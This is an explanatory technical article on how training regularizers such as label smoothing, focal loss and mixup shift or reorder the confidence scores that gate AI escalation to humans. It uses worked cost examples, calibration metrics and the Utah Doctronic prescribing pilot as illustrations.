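# How Training Regularizers Distort the Confidence Signals Used to Escalate to Humans

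## How a confidence score decides when a human is asked

Many AI systems that act on their own escalate hard cases, meaning they pass the case to a human, or ask one, instead of acting. The system estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and escalates if this confidence score is below a fixed threshold. For example, an agent that prescribes drugs can read a patient's record, choose a prescription, and then stop and send the case to a clinician if its confidence is below, say, 90%.

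The number is a confidence signal, a term for any number or statement that people take as an estimate of how likely a model's answer or action is to be right. Training shapes this signal, as it shapes everything else the model outputs. Developers routinely add regularizers, which are terms or devices that keep training stable or stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. Some regularizers change the confidence signal as a side effect, so a threshold that suited the old signal may not suit the new one. The system may then act on cases that should have gone to a human (under-escalation) or send humans cases it should have handled itself (over-escalation).

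Clinicians seem to care a good deal about this score. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) described such a mechanism to 136 American clinicians with prescribing authority and asked how much it affected their willingness to let AI agents prescribe. The strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism, was chosen by 67.4%. The clinicians also rated the patient safety of two agents relative to one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. An agent with a calibrated gate, whose confidence matches how often it is right, averaged 3.71. An agent with an uncalibrated gate averaged 2.06, below the midpoint, so on average the clinicians thought it more dangerous than an agent with no gate. The absolute figures deserve some caution because most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system and few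 liked autonomous prescribing in any form.

A related system has been running in Utah since January 2026, where software from Doctronic processes renewals for about 190 common drugs. Schedule B of the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the conditions that automatically send a case to a physician: clinical complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", conflicting information, or signs of a medication-related complication. It sets no numeric confidence threshold, so escalation may depend more on clinical rules than on any score.

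The early results still show both kinds of error. Over the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious, or roughly 9% of all requests. They wanted more information on 9% of the recommended renewals, or about 6% of all requests. The second figure may overstate the system's errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and that at least one of the two physicians found the decision appropriate for 97% of the recommended renewals. The sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A licensed practitioner authorizes every request in this phase, according to the Utah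 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so no renewal was issued on the system's recommendation alone.

That protection is meant to be temporary. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three further pilots that could eventually deliver care plans and medications without human review. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after the overly cautious escalations. Whether tuning can remove needless escalations without letting bad renewals through depends on how well the confidence score separates bad renewals from good ones.

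### The confidence signals in use

The oldest signal comes from classifiers, models that sort an input into one of k classes. The network computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice of using the top-class probability, the largest probability the model assigns to any class, as the model's confidence in its prediction.

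Language models are messier, because an answer is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token has its own probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string, which punishes length. Five tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.77, and twenty come to 0.36, though the model was equally sure at every step. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean instead. For an answer of m tokens with probabilities ℓ_1 to ℓ_m, the confidence is

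exp( (1/m) Σ_i ln ℓ_i )

which is 0.95 in both cases. A close relative is token entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) averages it over the tokens of several sampled answers and converts the result into a confidence that equals 1 at zero entropy and decays toward 0.

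*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that many strings can express the same meaning, so a token probability mixes uncertainty about the facts with variation in wording. Averaging token-level signals does not remove this problem. For example, a model that is certain the capital of France is Paris may still split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so its token entropy will make it look unsure.

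Sampling agreement avoids this problem by comparing whole answers. The system draws n answers to the same question, counts how many give the most common one, and divides by n, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. For free text, the system also needs a way to decide which answers match. Semantic entropy, a variant that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) credits to Kuhn and colleagues, puts two answers in the same group when each entails the other, then computes the entropy over groups instead of strings. Sampling takes n times as much compute, and the agreement score moves in steps of 1/n. Ten samples can give 0.9 or 1.0 but nothing in between, so a threshold of 0.95 requires all ten answers to match.

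A model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This stated confidence takes little computation to obtain and is available even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Because it is generated text, training that favors assured wording directly affects it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* finds that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence from it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that agreement among sampled answers is often better calibrated than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* includes a hybrid method, which asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

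Finally, the system may not output a confidence score. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, observe that an agent implicitly decides not to ask for guidance whenever it calls a tool or commits a change. The confidence and the threshold are then both internal to the model, and an outsider can only infer them from when the agent asks. The eight language models they tested differed widely.

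### Where regularizers enter training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it in the same way on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates outputs, a reward model trained to imitate human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a unit test for code, that marks each answer right or wrong.

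The early stages have a property that the later ones generally lack. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize cross-entropy, which charges the model −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token or label. This is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. If an outcome happens 80% of the time, the expected charge is

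−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

and the lowest point of that curve is at p = 0.8. So the objective itself pulls the probability toward the real frequency, at least on data like the training data and with enough of it. A regularizer adds a second term with some weight λ, and the lowest point moves to wherever the two terms balance. A reward for right answers or for answers that people like usually exerts no such pull to begin with, so regularizers in reinforcement learning act on a probability that nothing else is holding in place.

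Label smoothing and other penalties on confident predictions apply during supervised training. Label smoothing trains the model toward targets that give a little probability to every class. Entropy bonuses and the KL penalty apply during reinforcement learning. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over several actions, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Temperature scaling comes after training and divides the raw scores z by a constant before the softmax.

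It also matters which confidence signal a training method changes. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) distinguishes training that changes how a model expresses confidence, such as through a stated percentage or a hedge, from training that changes the distribution of its answers. The first kind can change the confidence a model states while leaving the agreement among its sampled answers largely unchanged.

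### The escalation threshold

The right threshold follows from two costs. Suppose that asking a human costs c_l in time and effort, that a wrong action costs c_w, which is larger, and that a right action costs nothing. If the system has probability p of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. Asking is cheaper when c_l < (1 − p)c_w, and rearranging gives the rule: ask when

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

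The right-hand side is the optimal threshold, τ*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that for a perfectly calibrated agent no other threshold does as well. If an error is four times as bad as asking a question, τ* is 0.75. It rises to 0.90 at ten times and 0.99 at a hundred times.

The derivation assumes that the costs are fixed and known, and that the human is always right. The second assumption holds by construction in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, because they treat the recorded human decision as the ground truth. It may fail elsewhere, and in Utah the second physician often disagreed with the first. If the human errs at a rate h, and human and system errors cost the same, the expected cost of asking is c_l + h·c_w. The threshold then drops to 1 − h − c_l/c_w, so it is worth asking the human a little less often.

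For example, a system might face 1,000 cases, with a 95% chance of being right in 600, 80% in 300 and 50% in 100. Asking a human costs $1 and an error costs $10, so the threshold is 0.9. If the scores equal the true chances, the system acts on the 600 cases and asks about the other 400. The questions cost $400 and the 30 expected errors among the 600 actions cost $300, for a total of $700. Acting on every case would lead to 140 expected errors and cost $1,400, while asking about every case would cost $1,000. Using the threshold therefore saves $300 compared with the cheaper of these alternatives.

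Now suppose that the score is off by a constant amount μ, so that the system sees p + μ where the truth is p. It asks when p + μ < τ*, which is the same as asking when

p < τ* − μ

A confidence score that is off by μ shifts the effective threshold by −μ, even though the configured threshold stays the same. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 4 and asking a human counts as a loss of 1. The system should then escalate any case with less than a 75% chance of being right. If the score runs 0.15 too high, the system escalates only below 60%, so a case with a 65% chance of being right goes through without review, at an expected loss of 1.4 instead of 1. If the score runs 0.15 too low, the system escalates everything below 90%, including a case with an 85% chance of being right, at a loss of 1 instead of an expected 0.6.

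Each case that lands on the wrong side of the threshold adds c_w·|p − τ*| to the expected cost, whether a human is asked unnecessarily or is not asked when needed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, when cases are spread over the whole range of p, expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. In the 1,000-case example, a bias of +0.05 adds no cost because it moves the effective threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 and no case lies between those values.

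High-stakes settings leave little room for bias in the confidence score. The threshold sets the chance of error the operator will tolerate, c_l/c_w, and a positive bias adds μ to it. If an error is a hundred times as bad as a question, the operator means to tolerate a 1% chance of error, but a bias of one percentage point doubles that to 2%.

### Measuring a score: calibration and discrimination

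A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which means that the score matches how often the model is right, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Formally, P(right | confidence = q) = q for every q. The second is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n cases into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

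ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − average confidence(B_m)|

ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so it hides the direction of the error, which an operator needs to know. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) make this criticism in *Two Sides of Miscalibration* and say that research has concentrated on overconfidence. They argue that underconfidence matters too, because it puts more correct predictions below the threshold, and human experts then have to check them unnecessarily. Their miscalibration score drops the absolute value, so a positive score means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. But errors in opposite directions then cancel across bins, not only within each bin as they do under ECE.

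The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score with no information gets 0.5. Even the true scores get only 0.76 in the 1,000-case example. Of the 140 expected errors, 30 fall in the group with a 95% chance of being right, and a score that only distinguishes the three groups cannot pick those 30 out.

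A risk–coverage curve is closer to what an operator experiences. It plots the error rate on the cases the system keeps against the share of cases it keeps, as the threshold varies. With the true scores, keeping 60% of cases gives an error rate of 5%, keeping 90% gives 10%, and keeping everything gives 14%. Once the costs are known the curve gives the total bill, because the average cost per case is

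c_l·(1 − coverage) + c_w·coverage·risk

At 60% coverage, this is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 per case, or 700 for the thousand cases. Changing the threshold moves the system to a different point on the same curve.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares the curve with the best possible one, which belongs to an oracle that keeps every correct prediction before any incorrect one. (The paper uses accuracy instead of risk, so its curves are flipped vertically. Rabanser and Papernot credit the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer to Chow in 1957 and later to El-Yaniv.) In the example, the oracle would keep the 860 right answers and ask about the 140 wrong ones, for a total of 140. Rabanser and Papernot divide the shortfall from the oracle into five sources: inherently unpredictable outcomes, limits of the model, ranking errors, statistical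 noise from finite data, and a remainder for imperfect optimization and data that changes after deployment. Ranking error is the source most relevant to a confidence signal. If the 95%, 80% and 50% in the example are all that anyone could know about these cases, the whole gap between 140 and 700 comes from unpredictability, and no change to training would close it.

AUROC and the risk–coverage curve usually agree, but Rabanser and Papernot warn that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a better curve. A lower AUROC does not necessarily raise the cost either, because ranking errors cost money only when they move cases across the threshold. If the 80% group and the 50% group swap scores, for example, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.69, but the cost stays at 700 since the system asks a human about both groups either way.

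In practice, improving calibration can also worsen discrimination. Zhu and colleagues tested popular calibration methods on image classifiers and found that many of them made right and wrong predictions harder to separate by confidence. Ao and colleagues dispute how general this is and argue that, with suitable techniques, calibration can help detect failures in certain tasks. Both positions are compatible with the arithmetic, because a calibrated score need not discriminate at all. Suppose all 1,000 cases score 0.86, the system's overall accuracy. The ECE is zero, but every score is below 0.9, so the system asks a human about every case, at a total cost of 1,000.

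### Three kinds of damage

Training can spoil a confidence signal by shifting its level, changing how it ranks cases, or removing the variation between them. The table shows the effect of each change on the same 1,000 cases. The ECE column is calculated with a separate bin for each score.

| Scores for the 95%, 80% and 50% groups | Cost at threshold 0.9 | Lowest cost at any threshold | ECE | AUROC |
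|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 700 | 700 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Raised by 0.12: 1.00, 0.92, 0.62 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.078 | 0.76 |
| Lowered by 0.12: 0.83, 0.68, 0.38 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.120 | 0.76 |
| Reordered: 0.92, 0.75, 0.97 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.46 |
| All equal: 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.50 |

If every score rises by 0.12, capped at 1, the 80% group scores 0.92 and clears the 0.9 threshold. The system then acts on 900 cases, makes 90 errors and asks 100 questions, for a total of 1,000. Any new threshold above 0.92 and up to 1 fixes this completely, because the system asks about the 300 cases in that group again and the total returns to 700. Adding 0.12 to the old threshold would give 1.02, which no score can reach, so the new threshold has to account for the cap. If every score instead drops by 0.12, all three groups fall below 0.9 and the system asks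 about every case, which a threshold of 0.75 fixes.

This also works if the shift is not constant. The risk–coverage curve stays the same under any distortion that preserves the order of the scores and creates no new ties, and an operator with enough cases whose outcomes are known can find a suitable threshold on the new scale. A threshold set by quota, which escalates whatever share of cases the reviewers have time for, would still escalate the same cases.

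Suppose instead that training changes the order of the scores, giving the 50% group 0.97, the 95% group 0.92 and the 80% group 0.75. At a threshold of 0.9, the system acts on the 50% group, where it makes 50 errors, and on the 95% group, where it makes 30. It asks a human about the 300 cases in the 80% group. The total is 1,100, which is higher than the total with no automation.

No threshold fixes this. If it is raised to 0.95, the system acts only on the cases where it is no better than a coin toss, at a cost of 1,400. If it is lowered to 0.7, the system acts on every case, which also costs 1,400. The best available setting is above 0.97, which costs 1,000, but the system then asks a human about all 1,000 cases and automates nothing. Rabanser and Papernot conclude more generally that recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scale has limited effect on the shortfall from the oracle,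 because it rarely changes the ranking of the cases, and that closing the gap requires a score that can reorder them.

The usual calibration measures detect this poorly. The reordered scores have an ECE of 0.080, nearly the same as the 0.078 for the scores raised by 0.12, though a new threshold fixes only the raised scores. With ten bins of equal width, a common choice, the scores 0.97 and 0.92 share a bin. One group's overconfidence then partly offsets the other's underconfidence, and the ECE of the reordered scores falls to 0.044. The signed score of Ao and colleagues is only +0.014, because average confidence is 0.874 and accuracy is 0.86. AUROC does detect the fault, at 0.46.

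If the scores lose all variation and every case gets 0.98, the system never asks a human and lets all 140 errors through, for a total penalty of 1,400. Changing the threshold can only make it ask about every case or none, so the lowest achievable penalty is again 1,000. With the original threshold, whether a flat score causes too little or too much escalation depends on its value. A flat score of 0.86, as above, makes the system escalate every case.

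Real signals seldom go completely flat, and a partial loss is harder to classify. Scores of 0.985, 0.980 and 0.975 for the three groups are still in the right order, and in principle a threshold of 0.983 brings the cost back to 700. In practice, the gaps between these scores can be too small to use. A model that writes its confidence in steps of five percentage points cannot express them, and agreement among ten samples is too coarse to show them. Case-to-case noise of one point would also hide them. This sort of compression starts as a shift in level and becomes a loss of variation once the remaining differences are smaller than the noise or the rounding.

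A shift in level can also make groups indistinguishable, because scores are capped at 1. Raising the true scores by 0.25 instead of 0.12 puts the 95% and 80% groups both at exactly 1. No threshold can then separate them, and the lowest possible cost rises from 700 to 1,000.

Doctronic's plan to tune its system relies on the overly cautious escalations coming from a score that runs too low. If they do, a new setting will remove them with little loss of safety. If the needless escalations and the doubtful renewals have similar scores, loosening the threshold will let more of both skip human review. Label smoothing, temperature scaling, entropy bonuses, KL penalties and reward models also shift the confidence signal, and the harm depends on whether the cases keep their order and remain distinguishable.

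## Label smoothing and other penalties on confident predictions

Label smoothing lowers a classifier's confidence scores and can also change their order. Developers have used it since 2016 because it often raises accuracy and curbs overconfidence. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports that label smoothing is so common on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, that papers sometimes do not mention using it. The researchers found it in the public training code of several widely used image model families, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt. A team that builds an escalation gate on a downloaded classifier may therefore be using smoothed scores without knowing it.

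### The drop in level

An ordinary training label sets a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes away a share α and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

target_k = (1 − α)·label_k + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labeled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The cross-entropy loss for this target splits into two parts, plus a constant:

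(1 − α)·cross-entropy + α·KL(u‖p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the classes, u is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first part is the ordinary loss with slightly less weight. The second pulls predictions toward uniform on every input. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), a paper on calibration in language models, gives this pull a weight of α/(1 − α) relative to the ordinary loss, which is 0.11 at α = 0.1 and 0.43 at α = 0.3.

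Cross-entropy is still a proper scoring rule, so a model that fits perfectly outputs the average of its targets. If a class is correct with probability q, that average is (1 − α)q + α/K, or 0.9q + 0.01 in the ten-class case. The score is therefore at most 0.91, even when the answer is certain. A threshold of 0.95 sends every case to a human, and a threshold of 0.90 sends every case where the model's answer has less than a 98.9% chance of being right.

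In the 1,000-case example from the previous section, the scores of the three groups fall from 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.865, 0.73 and 0.46. All three are now below the threshold of 0.90, so a human sees every case and the cost rises from 700 to 1,000. Applying the same formula to the threshold gives 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.82, which returns the cost to 700. If label smoothing had no other effect, an operator could correct for it by converting the threshold this way.

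Many real networks, however, are overconfident without smoothing, so smoothing can bring their confidence closer to their accuracy or push it too low. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) compares an image classifier trained on ImageNet with and without smoothing. On ImageNet, the plain network had an ECE of 3.4% and the smoothed one 5.9%. Accuracy fell from about 76% to 63% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. On that set, the plain network had an ECE of 8.1% and the smoothed one 3.6%. The likely reason is that smoothing lowered confidence by a similar amount on both sets, but the plain network was that overconfident only on ImageNet-v2.

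### The change in order

Xia and colleagues traced the second effect to the gradients, the quantities that determine how far each training step moves the model's raw scores. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to class k and q_k the true probability. The gradient of the expected loss on the raw score z_k is

plain: p_k − q_k

smoothed: p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K

Training moves a raw score against its gradient, so a positive gradient pushes the score down. Subtracting the first line from the second leaves what smoothing adds, αq_k − α/K. For the predicted class, q_k is the chance that the prediction is right, 1 − P_error. The extra downward push on the largest raw score is therefore

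α(1 − P_error) − α/K

The −α/K term doesn't change the softmax output because it shifts every class's raw score equally. The remaining term, α(1 − P_error), grows with the probability that the prediction is right, so smoothing holds down likely correct predictions more than likely errors.

In an example with ten classes and α = 0.1, a model gives its top class 0.90 on two images, but the true chance of being right is 95% for the first and 50% for the second. Plain training pushes the first image's top score up by 0.05 and the second's down by 0.40. Training with label smoothing pushes them down by 0.035 and 0.44. Smoothing therefore adds a downward push of 0.085 on the prediction that is probably right and 0.040 on the one that is equally likely to be right or wrong. The difference between the pushes on the two images falls from 0.45 to 0.405, so training separates their scores a tenth less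 strongly.

The smoothed targets alone don't change the order of the scores. The formula 0.9q + 0.01 rises with q, so a model that reached its target on every input would score the two images at 0.865 and 0.46, in the right order. The order can change only if the model fits some inputs better than others. On familiar images with plenty of training examples, it learns the smoothed target and its confidence falls. On rare or unusual images it may never get near the target, so a mistaken prediction can keep its original high score and end up ranked above the familiar, mostly correct cases.

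If this account is right, errors should have unusually large raw scores. Xia and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions that had the same top-class probability. The wrong ones had a higher maximum raw score on average in the smoothed networks, but the two groups looked similar in networks trained without smoothing.

### What this does at strict thresholds

For their main experiments, Xia and colleagues trained each network from scratch several times, varying only α and leaving out other techniques that alter the labels. On ImageNet, they used the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, and tested both on 40,000 held-out photographs. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, they tested on 5,000 pixels from each of 400 images.

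Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly when the system kept every case. As the system kept fewer, the smoothed networks had higher error rates than the plain ones, and a larger α widened the gap. At a tolerance of 1% error on ImageNet, all the smoothed networks had almost no coverage, so a system using them would have to send nearly every photograph to a human. In one street scene, the plain and smoothed networks both mistook part of a sidewalk for road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident about those pixels, while the plain network was much less certain. Replacing the top-class probability with entropy did not help, because entropy is computed from the same distorted probabilities.

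Xia and colleagues then deliberately made the fit uneven by adding 50,889 sketches of the same 1,000 classes to the 40,000 photographs, although the networks had trained only on photographs. For each network, they kept the 10% of images with the highest confidence scores. Because this share is fixed, an overall drop in confidence doesn't affect the comparison, and any differences come from how the scores rank the images and from changes in accuracy. The table shows the results for ResNet-50.

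| Training | Photographs kept | Wrong | Sketches kept | Wrong | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) | 168 |
| α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) | 470 |
| α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) | 774 |
| α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) | 905 |

At α = 0.1 the system lets through nearly three times as many errors as with plain training, and most of the increase comes from the unfamiliar sketches. Smoothing reduced the overall error rate on the combined set, so lower accuracy does not explain the increase. The pattern is milder in the vision transformer, where sketch errors rise from 6.3% to 11.9% at α = 0.1 and 20.0% at α = 0.3.

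The effect also appeared in smaller tests on bank-marketing records, online-shopping records and film reviews, though these tests used a very strong α of 0.6. It was weaker on the two sets of records. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because simple data are easier to fit evenly, which is consistent with their explanation of the effect, but they warn that these tests contained few errors and that the curves are noisy.

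### Too many questions and too few

One regularizer can therefore cause both unnecessary and missed escalations. Typical cases score lower than they should, so a system that keeps its old threshold escalates too often. Some wrong predictions still score high, so the system fails to escalate the cases that most needed human review.

In the 1,000-case example, suppose smoothing moves the groups to 0.865, 0.73 and 0.46 as before, but 40 of the 100 coin-toss cases are unfamiliar inputs that stay at 0.88. At the old threshold of 0.90, the system asks about every case, at a cost of 1,000. Reviewers complain, and the operator lowers the threshold to 0.87. The system now acts only on the 40 unfamiliar coin tosses, makes 20 errors and asks 960 questions, which raises the cost to 1,160. At the correctly converted threshold of 0.82, it acts on 640 cases, makes 50 errors and asks 360 questions, for a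 cost of 860. No other threshold does better, so 160 of the added cost remains as long as the system uses this score.

### Mixup, focal loss and related penalties

Several other training methods discourage confident predictions. The confidence penalty, or entropy regularization, subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss. Up to a constant, this is the same as penalizing KL(p‖u), the divergence from label smoothing with its two distributions swapped. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class and γ is a positive constant, so examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence contribute little to the loss.

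Another option is to penalize large raw scores directly. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the average absolute size of its raw scores (an L1 penalty). On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the penalty lowered ECE from 14.0% to 7.8% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 76.3%.

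Zhu and colleagues measured how these methods affect discrimination, and Singh and colleagues ran a similar comparison with other networks. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

| Training | ResNet110, CIFAR-10 (Zhu and colleagues) | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 (Singh and colleagues) | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 (Singh and colleagues) | ResNet-50, ImageNet (Singh and colleagues) |
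|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.938 | 0.868 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.851 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.844 | 0.901 | 0.865 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.845 | 0.924 | 0.852 |
| Confidence penalty | – | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| L1 penalty on raw scores | 0.872 | – | – | – |

Label smoothing does the most damage in every column, though on ImageNet focal loss is nearly as harmful. The confidence penalty does little harm in most of these tests, but Singh and colleagues point out that it also improved calibration the least, so it may have been weak at the settings they used. Focal loss is harder to judge. It worsened ResNet110's result very little but VGG-16's by more than six points, so a good result on one network is weak evidence about another.

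AUROC also doesn't show which predictions are damaged. Zhu and colleagues report the share of errors accepted when the threshold is loose enough to keep 95% of the right answers. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, this was 45.0% with plain training and 44.8% with label smoothing, so smoothing made no real difference at a loose threshold. But the area under the whole risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.0099 to 0.0245. The harm must be among the more confident predictions, as Xia and colleagues also saw on ImageNet. Smoothing might hardly affect a system that escalates only its least certain cases, but it could make a system useless if it acts only when it is very confident.

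The cause of the damage is less settled than the damage itself. The gradient argument gives the direction of the damage but not its size, and it is not obvious why a separating force that is a tenth weaker would lead to three times as many errors. The difference between datasets is also hard to explain this way. Singh and colleagues report that their plain network ended training with 99.99% accuracy on its own CIFAR-10 training images and only 77.9% on ImageNet's. If the smoothed CIFAR-10 network got similarly close to perfect, then by the end smoothing had almost no wrong training predictions left to treat more gently, yet that network's AUROC fell much further than the ImageNet network's. The imbalance may arise earlier in training, or something else may contribute. Zhu and colleagues suggest a broader cause, which is that these penalties push the confidence of all samples down to a low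 level and so erase information about which ones are hard. In their tests, label smoothing and mixup improved ECE overall but made it worse on the correct predictions, whose confidence had dropped too far.

Some training methods improve calibration without worsening discrimination. Zhu and colleagues also tried two methods that favor "flat" solutions, meaning network weights that can change a little without making right answers wrong. Combining the two raised ResNet110's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut its ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%. However, these methods do not seem to prevent label smoothing from harming discrimination. Xia and colleagues trained their vision transformer with one of them, and smoothing still degraded its ranking.

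*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that popular methods for recognizing inputs from unknown classes often make it harder to catch errors on known classes. A team could add such a method as a safety feature and end up with a worse escalation signal.

### Recovering the order from the raw scores

A new threshold cannot restore the order, but a different score from the same network sometimes can. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed logit normalization ("logit" is the usual name for a raw score). It needs no retraining. The method subtracts the average raw score, μ, and divides the largest result by the overall size of the vector:

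confidence = max_k (z_k − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p

where ‖x‖_p = (Σ|x_k|^p)^(1/p). The exponent p is not a probability here but a setting that the operator chooses, by trying several values on held-out cases with known answers.

Softmax depends on the differences between raw scores, while this measure depends more on their ratios. Consider two predictions among 1,000 classes. The two highest raw scores are 12 and 10 in the first prediction and 14 and 12 in the second, and the rest are zero. The gap is 2 both times, so softmax gives nearly the same confidence, 0.876 and 0.880. With p = 5, the normalized scores are 0.935 and 0.927, so the second prediction now ranks below the first.

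Normalization lowers confidence when raw scores are large, which helps a smoothed network because its errors tend to have larger raw scores than right answers with the same softmax confidence. In effect, smoothing moves some of the information about errors from the probabilities to the size of the raw scores, where normalization can still use it. Xia and colleagues found that normalization brought the risk–coverage curves of their smoothed networks close to those of plain ones, while keeping any gain in accuracy from smoothing. In plain networks, right and wrong predictions with the same softmax confidence have similar raw scores, so normalization changes little. Cattelan and Silva had already found that it helps some networks and not others, and they recommend using the ordinary top-class probability when it brings no improvement.

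The normalized score is not a probability, so a threshold of 0.90 has no meaning on it and the operator must choose a new one from cases with known outcomes. Normalization also does not correct every confident error. In one of the street scenes that Xia and colleagues show, a large mislabeled area stays among the most confident pixels after normalization. The method can use a full list of class probabilities instead of the raw scores, because it subtracts the average.

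Making α negative during training would reverse the push, but it leaves the loss with no lower bound. With ten classes and α = −0.1, the target becomes 1.09 for the labeled class and −0.01 for each of the others. No probability can match those values, and the loss keeps falling as the model drives the other classes' probabilities toward zero. Xia and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier work that used negative smoothing and could not get training to run stably.

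### Language models

Predicting the next token is also classification, with the whole vocabulary as the classes, so label smoothing can apply to every token during fine-tuning. It has rarely been used there, partly because it takes more memory. Ordinary cross-entropy code can avoid storing a score for every token in the vocabulary, but smoothing needs all the scores. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) presents code that cut the peak memory for computing the smoothed loss from about 16,000 to 1,164 megabytes in one test, so label smoothing may become more common in fine-tuning.

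One reason to use label smoothing is that instruction tuning makes open models overconfident, as Huang and colleagues found. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on examples of people's requests and good responses. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration in every language tested, even those unlikely to appear in the tuning data, and also tries label smoothing as a remedy.

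Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, both without label smoothing and with α = 0.1, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Smoothing lowered ECE throughout and left accuracy about the same. On MMLU, a multi-subject exam, the ECE of one version of LLaMA3-8B fell from 5.0% to 1.2%, while its accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. The ECE of one version of Gemma2-2B fell from 34.1% to 2.0%.

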